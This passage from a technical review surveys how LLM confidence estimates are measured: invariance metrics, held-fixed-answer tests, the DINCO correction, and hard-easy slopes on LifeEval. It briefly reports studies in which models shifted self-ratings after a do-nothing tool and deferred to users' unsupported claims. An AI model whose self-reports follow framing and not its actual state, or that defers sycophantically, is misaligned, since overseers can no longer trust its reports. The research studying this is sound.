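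When a model states its confidence in words or round numbers, many answers can tie, and how a metric handles those ties can change which method ranks best. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on a set of movie-review sentences, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. They compared five methods by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accuracy rises as a system withholds more of its least confident answers. When they connected the few available thresholds with straight lines, the method that measured confidence as the share of four sampled answers that agreed ranked first, with 0.808. The same method ranked last, with 0.683, when they used a step curve, which counts only thresholds a user could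 choose.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity to the answer

None of these metrics compares estimates across wordings. Xia and colleagues designed three that compare them across prompts or answers, and none of the three needs to know which answers are right. Let f(y, x, t) be the confidence in answer y to question x under prompt t. Robustness takes the standard deviation (SD) of the confidence over several equivalent prompts and averages it over N questions:

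robustness = 1 − (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> SD<sub>j</sub>[f(y<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>, t<sub>j</sub>)].

For the other two metrics, the model answers each question ten times and a second model groups the answers by meaning. Call the largest group L and the smallest group S. Stability is the same formula applied to the answers in L, which differ in phrasing but not in meaning:

stability = 1 − (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> SD<sub>y in L<sub>i</sub></sub>[f(y, x<sub>i</sub>, t)].

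Sensitivity compares the confidence gap between the two groups with the gap inside the largest one:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> |D(L<sub>i</sub>, S<sub>i</sub>) − D(L<sub>i</sub>, L<sub>i</sub>)|,

where D(G, H) is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from G and an answer from H.

#### A simulation with four estimators

In the simulation described earlier, with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, Xia and colleagues compared four estimators on 100,000 questions with ten answers each. The oracle gives 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. The difficulty-only estimator, which the paper calls "constant", gives every answer its question's success probability. The random estimator gives each answer 1 with that same probability and otherwise gives 0. The constant estimator always gives 0.5.

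| Estimator | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty-only | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Constant | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The difficulty-only scores follow from the set-up. Its estimate equals s, so its expected Brier score is the average of s(1 − s):

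∫₀¹ s(1 − s) ds = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

For AUROC, note that questions with a high s supply more of the right answers. Among right answers, the density of s is therefore 2s, and among wrong answers it is 2(1 − s). The chance that a right answer comes from a question with s above some value u is 1 − u². Averaging this over the wrong answers gives

∫₀¹ (1 − u²) · 2(1 − u) du = 2(1 − 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4) = 5/6.

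An estimator can therefore do well on calibration and discrimination without looking at the answer. Xia and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, and it is one when choosing between several answers to the same question. But the difficulty-only estimator is ideal for deciding whether to attempt a task at all. It scores 0.00 on sensitivity, the same as the constant estimator, because the metric measures sensitivity to the answer and not to difficulty.

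The random estimator scores 0.18 for sensitivity even though its flips carry no information about the individual answer. This is partly because the formula takes an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction add to the score.

#### Ten methods on eleven models

Xia and colleagues then tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models and four sets of factual questions. They could use only five of the ten on GPT-4o, the only closed model. To test robustness, they kept each question the same but worded the instruction to answer it in ten different ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer for the question". They counted only the instructions that led to an answer with the same meaning, which left between 64% and 88% of them, depending on the questions. This is a sensible way to isolate invariance, but it leaves out the cases where the wording affected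 the model most.

The averages for five of the methods on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, show the general pattern. P(IK) here is a probe on the last token of the question, and SAPLMA is a similar probe on the last token of the answer. The hidden score reduces the model's internal activations to a single statistic and converts that into a probability.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
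|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Hidden score | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| P(IK) | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| P(True) | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| SAPLMA | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

The hidden score has the lowest ECE of all ten methods but barely ranks answers better than chance, so it behaves much like estimator A. Stated confidence is almost perfectly robust but misses the success rate by 37 points. P(True) and SAPLMA react most to the answer but are less steady. Across all methods, models and question sets, robustness and stability were high and sensitivity was low. The rank correlation was −0.80 between stability and sensitivity, and −0.33 between robustness and AUROC. These negative correlations are partly mechanical, since an estimator that hardly varies will hardly vary with the wording either.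 A developer who selects a method by robustness alone is therefore likely to pick an uninformative one.

When Xia and colleagues varied the confidence question instead of the instruction to answer, the robustness of stated confidence fell from 0.986 to 0.913. The average standard deviation rose from about 1 point to about 9, a change that looks small on the metric's scale.

#### What the three metrics miss

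The scale of robustness and stability makes bad results look acceptable. The largest possible SD for numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so neither score can fall below 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same correct answer under ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 100% under five of them and 0% under the other five. It still had a robustness of 0.50 on this question. Averaging across questions hides such cases, because a score of 0.99 could mean an SD of 0.01 on every question or an even split between 0 and 1 on one question in fifty. It is clearer to report the SD itself, along with the share of questions whose SD exceeds some limit.

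The sensitivity score does not measure whether right answers receive higher values than wrong ones. In the simulation, an estimator that gave 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one would score 1.00 on both stability and sensitivity, though its AUROC would be 0. Because the score uses an absolute value, it can also count as sensitivity a case where values vary more among equivalent answers than between answers with different meanings. For example, if three equivalent answers receive 0, 0.5 and 1 and an answer with a different meaning receives 0.5, the average gap between groups is 0.33 and the average gap inside the largest group is 0.44. The resulting score is 0.11 instead of −0.11.

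Different answers should not always receive different confidence, because two wrong answers with different meanings both deserve a low estimate. The simulation avoids this problem by treating all wrong answers to a question as having the same meaning, but real models make many different mistakes. To check how far the metric follows correctness, Xia and colleagues compared pairs of groups where one answer was right and the other wrong with pairs where both were right or both were wrong. Sensitivity was higher for the mixed pairs with P(True) (0.35 against 0.23) and SAPLMA (0.27 against 0.17). For the other eight methods, the difference was at most 0.02 in either direction, so any sensitivity they show seems to have little to do with whether the answer is right.

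P(IK) necessarily scores zero because it gives every answer to a question the same number. Yet it had the best average ranking across all six metrics. On PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, its AUROC of 0.82 and Brier score of 0.16 were close to those of the simulated difficulty-only estimator. Testers need to measure directly how estimates made in advance change with difficulty.

### A joint report

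One way to do this is to compare changes. For each pair of conditions, say a task with and without a hint, the tester records the change in success probability, Δs, and the change in self-assessment, Δb, and fits the line

Δb = α + βΔs.

The ideal slope β is 1 and the ideal intercept α is 0. The intercept is informative only if the pairs have a direction, such as from "without the hint" to "with the hint". An α of 0.10 then means that hints raise confidence by 10 points even when they don't help. If the data include each pair in both directions, the intercept is automatically zero.

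The slope can't reveal an error in the overall level or the effect of equivalent wordings. The report therefore needs two more parts. One is the spread of estimates across wordings that have passed an equivalence test. The other is a proper score, together with the score of a constant predictor on the same attempts. For the three estimators, with all pairs of tasks in the regression, the result is:

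| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of changes | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| SD across equivalent wordings | 0 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Expected Brier score (constant: 0.249) | 0.249 | 0.164 | 0.229 |

The robustness formula would give A and C a score of 1 and B a score of 0.92, so a table with only ECE and robustness would rank A first on both. The slope reveals A's flaw and also distinguishes C from the true probabilities, which AUROC could not do. C is too confident on the hard tasks and not confident enough on the easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect.

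The Brier score already ranks the three correctly, but it can't identify the fault. A steady estimator that was 8.2 points too high on every task would have the same score as B. A formula from Li and colleagues separates such errors. Suppose each task i has m versions, and let δ be the difference between the change in confidence and the change in success from one version to another. Then

E[(b − s)²] = E<sub>i</sub>[(b̄<sub>i</sub> − s̄<sub>i</sub>)²] + E<sub>i</sub>[(1/2m²) Σ δ²],

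where b̄<sub>i</sub> and s̄<sub>i</sub> are averages over the versions and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of them. The first part is the error in each task's average and the second is the error in following changes within a task. For A and C, all the squared error is in the first part (0.092 and 0.071). For B, all of it is in the second (0.007). Li and colleagues use versions with different amounts of evidence, so in their work the second part measures sensitivity. With equivalent wordings it measures invariance. A thorough test would include both kinds of version and calculate the second part separately for each.

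If the model samples its stated confidence at random, it can answer the same confidence question with 80% one time and 90% the next. The tester should therefore also repeat one wording several times as a baseline and check how much larger the variation between wordings is. Because several changes can come from one task, the tester should compute confidence intervals for the slope by resampling whole tasks.

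#### Why noisy success rates flatten the slope

In practice, the tester doesn't know s and uses the success rate in n attempts. Errors in this rate spread out the horizontal axis without moving the self-assessments, so the fitted line is too flat. If V is the variance of the true changes and E is the variance that sampling adds to them, the expected slope is about

β × V / (V + E).

For tasks with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the factor is n/(n + 2), where n is the number of attempts per task. A perfect estimator would therefore show a slope of only 0.33 with one attempt, 0.83 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred.

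Small changes are much harder to measure. Suppose edits raise or lower the success probability by about 10 points on tasks where it starts near one half. The true changes then have a variance of 0.01, and estimating each change from n attempts per version adds a sampling variance of about 0.5/n. With ten attempts per version, a perfect estimator would get a slope of about 0.17, hardly distinguishable from C's. It would get 0.67 with 100 attempts and 0.95 with 1,000. A low slope from a handful of attempts is therefore not evidence that a model fails to notice difficulty.

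One remedy is to divide the attempts into two halves and measure every change twice, as Δp₁ and Δp₂. The errors in the two halves are independent, so

β ≈ Cov(Δb, Δp₂) / Cov(Δp₁, Δp₂)

removes the flattening, though the estimate becomes unstable if the true changes are tiny. The same noise does much less harm in training. Li and colleagues train confidence to match success rates from a limited number of sampled answers, and there the errors average out, because the noisy rate is the thing to predict and not the thing to predict from.

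A slope below 1 can also come from a perfectly calibrated estimator that has limited information. Suppose an estimator can only tell that the first two tasks are easy and the last two are hard, and it gives 0.8 to the easy pair and 0.25 to the hard pair. These estimates are calibrated and can't be improved without more information, but their slope is 0.82. Regressing the changes in success on the changes in self-assessment separates this case from C. The calibrated estimator gets a slope of exactly 1 in that direction, while C gets 5.4, which means that C's differences should be stretched more than fivefold. Sampling noise doesn't bias this reversed slope, so it is worth reporting alongside the other one whenever attempts are few.

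#### The ratio of variances

An easier summary to compute is the variance of the estimates between tasks divided by their variance across equivalent wordings of the same task. It can be badly misleading because it doesn't use success rates, even though it seems to capture both properties by favoring estimates that vary a lot with the task and little with the wording.

B has a ratio of 13.8. C has an infinite ratio because its estimates never change with the wording, even though they change far too little with difficulty. Another estimator, D, gives higher confidence to shorter questions, in a set where the hardest task happens to have the shortest text. Its average estimates are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 from the easiest task to the hardest. Paraphrases differ slightly in length, so its estimates also move by 10 points up or down with the wording. D has the same ratio as B, but its slope is −0.99.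 A high ratio means that an estimator's confidence depends on something about the task, which need not be the chance of success.

Length can also be a partly valid cue, which makes it harder to spot an estimator that relies on it. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, compared the length of a model's written solution with the share of other models that failed the problem. On two sets of competition mathematics, the average rank correlations were 0.49 and 0.57. Solution length is known only after the attempt, but question length could play a similar role in some test sets. An estimator that followed question length would then have both a high variance ratio and a positive slope. The tester can catch this by including pairs of tasks with equal length but different success probabilities. On these pairs, an estimator that follows only length will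 have a slope of zero.

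## Testing invariance when ability is held fixed

Showing that success rates on two wordings of a task differ by less than 5 percentage points can take about 2,000 attempts on each. A tester can avoid needing so many attempts by designing the test so that the chance of success cannot change. The tester can keep an answer the system has already given, already marked right or wrong, and vary only how the system's confidence is obtained. Alternatively, the tester can set a task whose outcome is the same whatever the system does. In both designs, any change in the system's self-assessment cannot be due to a change in ability.

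The same logic applies to estimates the system gives before it attempts a task. If the attempts run in separate prompts that never contain the confidence question, rewording that question cannot affect the attempts.

### The same answer in three contexts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang asked five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from four datasets, which makes 20 pairs of model and dataset. Each model gave a short answer and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the stated probability and the mark. They then computed the token confidence of that same answer after three different texts:

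- **Bare context:** the user's message contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the answer opens the model's message.
- **"Answer:" slot:** the word "Answer:" moves to the start of the model's message.
- **"Guess:" slot:** the user's message is the original prompt, which asks for a guess and its probability, and the model's message starts with "Guess:". The model had produced its answer in this context.

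Earlier studies disagree about whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated, so Kim and Kang measured how much this comparison depends on how the scores are obtained. In the bare context, the average absolute difference between the expected calibration errors of stated and token confidence was 0.304. Moving to the "Guess:" slot changed that difference by 0.287 on average, so the context mattered about as much as the choice between the two methods. The move reversed which method looked better calibrated in 8 of the 20 pairs. The change was at least as large in four larger models, the biggest of which had 72 billion parameters.

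The average ECE of token confidence was almost the same in the bare context (0.309) and the "Guess:" slot (0.308), although average token confidence rose from 15% to 73%. ECE ignores the direction of an error, and token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairs in the bare context but above accuracy in all 20 in the "Guess:" slot. The ranking of answers by token confidence also changed, so a single rescaling can't turn one set of scores into the other. Token confidence separated right from wrong answers better in the "Guess:" slot in all 20 pairs, with an average AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.568 in the bare context.

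Not all of this is a malfunction, because token confidence also reflects uncertainty about phrasing. After a bare question, the model may be about to write a full sentence, so it gives a one-word answer a low probability even if it can answer correctly.

The prompt ablation, which adds parts of the prompt one at a time, fits this explanation. Kim and Kang combined four versions of the user's message with the two markers and scored the same answers in all eight combinations. With the question alone and "Answer:", token confidence had an AUROC of 0.549, well below the 0.702 of stated confidence. Adding an instruction to reply with only a short guess raised the AUROC of token confidence to 0.722. Asking for a probability mattered less. With "Guess:" as the marker, it changed AUROC by only 0.002 but raised average token confidence from 66% to 73%. With "Answer:", it lowered AUROC by 0.033 and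 left the average almost unchanged. The effect of each edit depends on the others, so no edit accounts for a fixed share of the total effect.

Multiple-choice questions provide a further check because every prompt, including the bare one, asked for only a letter, which leaves little room for differences in phrasing. On these questions, changing the context shifted the ECE difference by at most 0.057 in four of the five models, but in Qwen3.5-9B it shifted by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other.

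Anyone who uses a threshold on token confidence should choose it using the prompt the system will run with. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction in one context and applied it in another, the Brier score was 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a correction fitted in the second context.

### Supplying the answer

To test stated confidence, Kim and Kang inserted an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and had the model add only the probability. When they inserted the model's own answer, average confidence changed by at most 2.2 points for any combination of model and dataset, so the procedure itself causes little distortion.

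TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. Models gave the standard form 11.4 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both are correct. They gave it only 7.4 points more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The wording of a right answer therefore affected confidence more than correctness did. When the first alternative was used as the right answer, models gave the wrong answer 1.9 points more confidence. Familiarity is a likely cause, because the standard form matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases, while the first alternative matched them in 18%. Tests that compare right and wrong answers should include more than one form of the right answer.

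The models gave low confidence to answers that made no sense, averaging 18% when the supplied answer belonged to a different question. On questions they had got wrong, their confidence in their own wrong answer was 4.4 points higher than in another model's wrong answer, and about the same as in the correct one. They weren't told who wrote each answer, so they may simply have favored what they already believed.

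Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues varied who appeared to have written an answer. When it appeared to be the model's own, confidence rose by 18 points in stated percentages, 16 points in P(True) and 27 points in confidence phrases. The rise in stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. The researchers recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, because this improved calibration. However, they had each model rate all four options of every question, three of which are wrong, and almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings will improve calibration on such a set. The remedy needs to be tested separately on the answers a model actually chooses.

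### Suggestibility and how to correct for it

The plausible wrong answers that Kim and Kang supplied still received an average confidence of 76%, only about 6 points less than the correct answers to the same questions. At most one of the two answers can be right, so their confidences should add up to no more than 100%, but they added up to more than 150%.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, attribute such overconfidence partly to suggestibility, meaning that a model becomes more confident in a claim because the prompt contains it. A model that has never learned who Kang Ji-hwan is might report 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990.

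To look for this tendency, they had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and rate each one in a separate prompt. They added up the ratings for each question, counting near-duplicates only once. Coherent ratings for competing answers can't total more than 1. The totals were higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly, as the hypothesis predicts. But the model rejected every candidate for some of those questions, and the total exceeded 1 for many questions it had answered correctly.

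Their correction, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), assumes that suggestibility multiplies the confidence in all competing claims by the same factor. If the undistorted confidences add up to 1, that factor equals the observed total, so dividing by the total removes it. For an answer a with confidence c(a) and competing claims d that the model has generated itself (the distractors), the corrected confidence is

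c(a) / max[1, c(a) + Σ<sub>d</sub> w<sub>d</sub> c(d)].

The weight w<sub>d</sub> is small for a distractor that a separate small model judges to repeat another one or not to contradict the answer. Suppose the model being tested gives 60% to 1980, 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1985, and all weights are 1. The total is 1.5, so the confidence in 1980 falls to 40%. If the other two years had received 5% each, the total would be 0.7 and the confidence would stay at 60%. DINCO then averages the corrected confidence with the share of newly sampled answers that agree with the original one.

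On TriviaQA, the division alone lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.240 to 0.171, and the full method lowered it to 0.097. AUROC also rose, from 0.817 to 0.879. The weights are essential, because dividing without them raised ECE to 0.358. On SimpleQA, DINCO cut GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.547 to 0.089. A version that works without token probabilities reached 0.161, but its AUROC was only 0.605, compared with 0.750 for counting how many sampled answers agree. For closed models, DINCO can correct the overall level of confidence but may be a poor way to identify wrong answers.

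The formula should also help with invariance when a new confidence question changes all the ratings in proportion. If every rating rises by a fifth of its value, so do the top and bottom of the fraction, and the result stays the same, provided the total was already above 1. A shift that adds the same number of points to every rating won't cancel, and neither will one that affects only the model's own answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's main experiments measured calibration and discrimination, so a tester would have to measure the gain in invariance directly.

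Accepting a supplied claim can be reasonable, because someone's assertion can be evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) varied who made a false claim while keeping the claim and the question the same. Models followed apparently credible outside sources far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. A reasonable reader would behave partly this way, but the models also followed the user's unsupported claim more often than a neutral third party's, which is harder to defend. For an invariance test, the supplied answer should come without a source, or the prompt should state that the answer's presence is not evidence of whether it is true.

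### A task that cannot succeed

Holding answers fixed can test only estimates of finished work. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested reports that models make while working. Szeider gave four frontier models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) an impossible task without telling them it was impossible. They had to submit data for validation, but the validation system rejected every submission and returned a new requirement each time. With every tool call, the models had to rate how aversive their current state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

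The models could also call a tool described as clearing internal buffers and restoring equilibrium, which had no effect on the task. None of the study's 200 runs succeeded. After a model used the tool, its rating at the next call was 1.17 points lower on average (95% interval 0.95 to 1.39). The fall was about 1.4 to 1.5 points in three of the models and 0.38 in GPT-5.1, whose ratings started low.

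Because the models decided when to call the tool, they may have called it when their ratings were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. Szeider ran a control with a neutral tool that only reported the system's status. Ratings fell by 0 to 0.57 points after its use, depending on the model. In a joint analysis, ratings fell by 0.87 points more after the relief tool than after the neutral one. This is good evidence that the framing had an effect, though the models might still have called the two tools at different moments. A tester could rule that out by inserting the tool's message at random steps.

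Two further sets of runs separately tested the tool's description and the message it returned. The relief description with a neutral message lowered ratings by 1.29 points, as much as the full version. The relief message with a neutral description had no effect on GPT-5.1 and lowered the other models' ratings by 0.63 to 1.61 points. The separation was incomplete because the "neutral" description still offered a fresh start and the "neutral" message still announced a reset.

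An aversiveness rating is a rating of strain, not an estimate of ability, so it could change even though the chance of success was zero throughout. Szeider allows for two explanations. The models may have written whatever fitted a story of relief, or the description may have changed their internal state, as a placebo changes a patient's pain, and the models may have reported that change accurately. Either way, the rating is poor evidence of progress on the task, which is what a developer would want it to show.

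One condition came closer to a self-assessment. Szeider told the models that the rating should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding and that words such as "equilibrium" were cosmetic. Changing the wording still lowered Gemini's ratings by 2.41 points (1.71 if every use of the tool counts equally) and Grok's by 1.12. Claude Opus never called the tool under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 called it too rarely to judge the effect.

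The same test can measure confidence directly. Szeider suggests a "confidence boost" tool that does nothing, or a message saying that calibration is complete. The tester would ask the model for the probability that its next submission will succeed. A model that doesn't know the task is impossible should lower its estimate as rejections accumulate, and should not raise it after using the dummy tool. After many rejections, the evidence may be too strong for any framing to matter. A validator that accepts 40% of submissions at random, regardless of content, would leave more room for an effect while keeping the chance of success fixed.

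### When stated confidence is stable

Other checks found much more stability. *Look It Up* put 100 factual questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two prompts. One asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1, and the other asked it to give a confidence score in the same range along with the answer. The scores from the two prompts had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88.

These correlations show that a small change of wording largely preserves which questions get high confidence. They still allow sizable changes on single questions. If the scores have the same standard deviation σ under both prompts and correlate at r, their difference has a standard deviation of

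σ √[2(1 − r)].

With σ = 20 points and r = 0.85, that is 11 points, part of which may come from the newly written answers.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) made a larger change to the confidence question by asking for a percentage in a differently structured prompt. Overconfidence changed by less than 10 points in four of five models. Their confidence was stable but far too high, since it had been 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) replaced a numerical scale with verbal phrases and also found strong agreement between the two for ratings of confidence, ability and other aspects of competence.

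In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found almost no invariance when five small Qwen2.5 models expressed confidence as a percentage, as one of five labels, and by choosing to answer or pass. The correlations between the three pairs of formats were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, all below the minimum of 0.60 set in advance. One reason is that 87% of the percentages were 90 or higher, and such a narrow range limits how strongly they can correlate with the other formats. But the models also contradicted their stated confidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering had a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. The models still passed 27% of the time when they had stated 90% or more.

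These studies likely conflict for at least two reasons, the size of the prompt change and the models tested. *Look It Up* gave frontier models two nearly synonymous prompts, whereas Ghosh and colleagues compared quite different response formats in models of at most 7 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues' robustness tests also found that changing the scale or single words disturbed confidence less than adding verbal expressions did, and that models of up to 32 billion parameters were less steady.

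Confidence ratings are only partly stable when the answer is held fixed. For 99 trivia answers, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* compared the original rating with ratings from a paraphrased question and from one that asked for the probability of being wrong. In both Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, ratings changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and by at least 20 points for 4% to 9% of answers. The average alone would hide these large changes, which are the most likely to alter a decision. Some of Claude's changes may be due to chance, because its temperature could not be set to zero.

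Models can also look stable because they use so few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that three values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's reports on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. A model that repeats one number this often will pass many invariance tests without assessing anything. In all seven models tested, confidence reflected correctness slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale. On a scale from 60 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty), 80 should mean what 50 means on the usual scale, but the models kept reporting numbers near the top.

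### A recipe for an invariance test

The test's design depends on when the system gives its estimate. Whatever the timing, the test also needs to include a change that should move the estimate. Otherwise, a model that always reports 95% would pass.

| Estimate | Hold fixed | Vary | Change that should move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the answer | Question, exact answer and its mark | Confidence question, scale, whose message contains the answer | A plausible wrong answer |
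| In advance | Task prompt, tools and settings, with attempts in separate prompts | Confidence question and scale | A much easier or harder task |
| During a task | A rule for success that the system can't influence | A dummy tool or message at random steps | A change in the rule that the system is told about |

Tests of the confidence question can usefully include several close paraphrases, a version that asks for the probability of failure, and at least one other scale. The analysis should keep these groups separate, since a model may give consistent estimates across paraphrases but not across scales. When the model estimates its confidence after answering, substituting a second correct form of the same answer tests whether the estimate depends on spelling. Personas don't belong in this set unless the tester has shown that they leave performance unchanged, and repeated challenges in a conversation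 need their own test because they can add evidence.

The tester should ask every version of the confidence question at least twice, because the model's ratings may vary by chance even when the wording stays the same. The mean squared difference between ratings under two wordings includes both this noise and the effect of wording. Subtracting the mean squared difference between repeats of the same wording, averaged over both wordings, removes the noise and leaves the squared effect of wording. For example, if the root-mean-square difference is 9 points between wordings and 5 points between repeats, the wording accounts for √(81 − 25), or about 7.5 points.

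The results should include the average change with its sign, which reveals a uniform shift, and the typical size of the change on single questions. They should also include the share of cases that cross the threshold the software will use and the number of unreadable replies. When Kim and Kang switched to a scale from 0 to 100, Llama-3-8B left out the required label so often that they could keep only 26% of its replies, and a comparison based on those may not represent the rest.

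Their checklist for reporting covers most of what another tester would need to repeat the measurement:

- the prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer
- confirmation that the token confidence and the mark both refer to the model's own answer, since scoring the reference answer instead lowered token confidence by 46 points in the "Guess:" slot
- the full text before the answer when token confidence is read, including the chat formatting, and the point where the answer starts
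- the way of combining the token probabilities
- the rule for marking answers, and the answer format
- a ranking metric such as AUROC beside ECE
- the method and bins used for ECE
- intervals for the difference between two methods, computed on the same answers
- the source and exact spelling of any supplied answer

An invariance test should add the full text of every confidence question, the response scale, the exact model version and the number of repeats.

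## Testing the response to real changes in difficulty

To test whether a model's self-assessment responds to difficulty, a tester needs tasks that vary in difficulty for that model. The measure of difficulty is the model's own probability of success, with its tools and reasoning budget fixed. School level, expert ratings and question length are convenient proxies for it.

### Difficulty for people and for models

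School level can be a misleading guide to how difficult questions are for a model, even on average. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3 Sonnet correctly answered 44% of multiple-choice questions in high-school physics, 51% in college physics and 54% in graduate-level biology. If its confidence had fallen as the level rose, that would have looked sensible, but its accuracy was rising.

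Human difficulty ratings for single problems are only moderately better. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, Bao and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of eight models that failed each problem, and found rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.54. Other models' failures aren't a safe substitute either. When the researchers split the eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways, the median correlation between the groups' difficulty rankings was 0.46 on one set and 0.82 on the other. Each model answered each problem only once, so part of this disagreement is due to chance.

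Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, looked inside the same models for both difficulty for humans and difficulty for the model. They used about 4,000 contest problems, each with a difficulty score estimated from the results of students who sat the contests. To measure the models' success rates, they sampled 50 answers per problem from small Qwen models and five from gpt-oss-20b. They then trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, some to predict the human score and others to predict the model's own success rate.

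The predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. Question length was a weak predictor of both, at 0.15 for human difficulty and 0.19 to 0.30 for success rate.

For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation with success fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort, while the correlation with human difficulty hardly changed. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes success harder to predict from the activations. Some of the fall is probably due to measurement, because five attempts allow only six possible success rates and a stronger model succeeds every time on more problems. The correlation for a baseline that used only the words of the question also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25.

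They also found that, at every level of reasoning effort, the probe trained on the model's own success predicted its failures better than the human scores did. A tester who grades self-assessments against human ratings could therefore reward a model for knowing what students find hard rather than what it finds hard itself.

### LifeEval

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used LifeEval, a test for which they could calculate every success probability, to avoid the noise in estimated success rates.

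A LifeEval prompt gives the sex of an American and an age that the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the chance q<sub>i</sub> that a person aged i dies before the next birthday. For someone who has reached age a, a guess g with a tolerance of r years succeeds with probability

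s = Σ<sub>i=g−r</sub><sup>g+r</sup> q<sub>i</sub> Π<sub>j=a</sub><sup>i−1</sup> (1 − q<sub>j</sub>),

where ages below a contribute nothing. The product is the chance of surviving from a to i.

Each question has a ceiling, the highest s that any guess could reach. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as one minus its ceiling. With a tolerance of one year, the ceiling is low for everyone, but with a tolerance of 20 years, it is close to 1 for a man who has reached 80. The ceiling averaged 56.8% over all questions.

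They asked 11 models 808 of these questions. With a tolerance of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability of success was 9.6%. With a tolerance of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models were far too confident on the hardest questions and not confident enough on the easiest ones. Their confidence rose by 46 points as the questions got easier, while the actual probability of success rose by 82.

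### The hard-easy slope

Psychologists have long found the same hard-easy effect in people. To measure it, suppose that confidence is a straight-line function of the success probability, b = α + βs. Overconfidence is then

b − s = α − (1 − β)s.

With difficulty d = 1 − s, this becomes

b − s = (α + β − 1) + (1 − β)d.

Overconfidence therefore rises with difficulty at the rate 1 − β, the hard-easy slope. This slope is 1 for a constant predictor (β = 0), 0 for a perfect estimator (β = 1), and negative for an estimator that exaggerates differences in difficulty. The line through the two LifeEval averages has β = 0.56 and a hard-easy slope of 0.44. The line crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence as the success probability rises past about 66%.

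Michael and colleagues fitted the slope for each model, using the difficulty set by the ceiling. The table's last column shows the share of answers whose written reasoning gave strong evidence that the model had learned specific values from the life tables.

| Model | Average success probability | Average confidence | Hard-easy slope | Strong evidence of table knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 | 0% |
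| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 | 0% |
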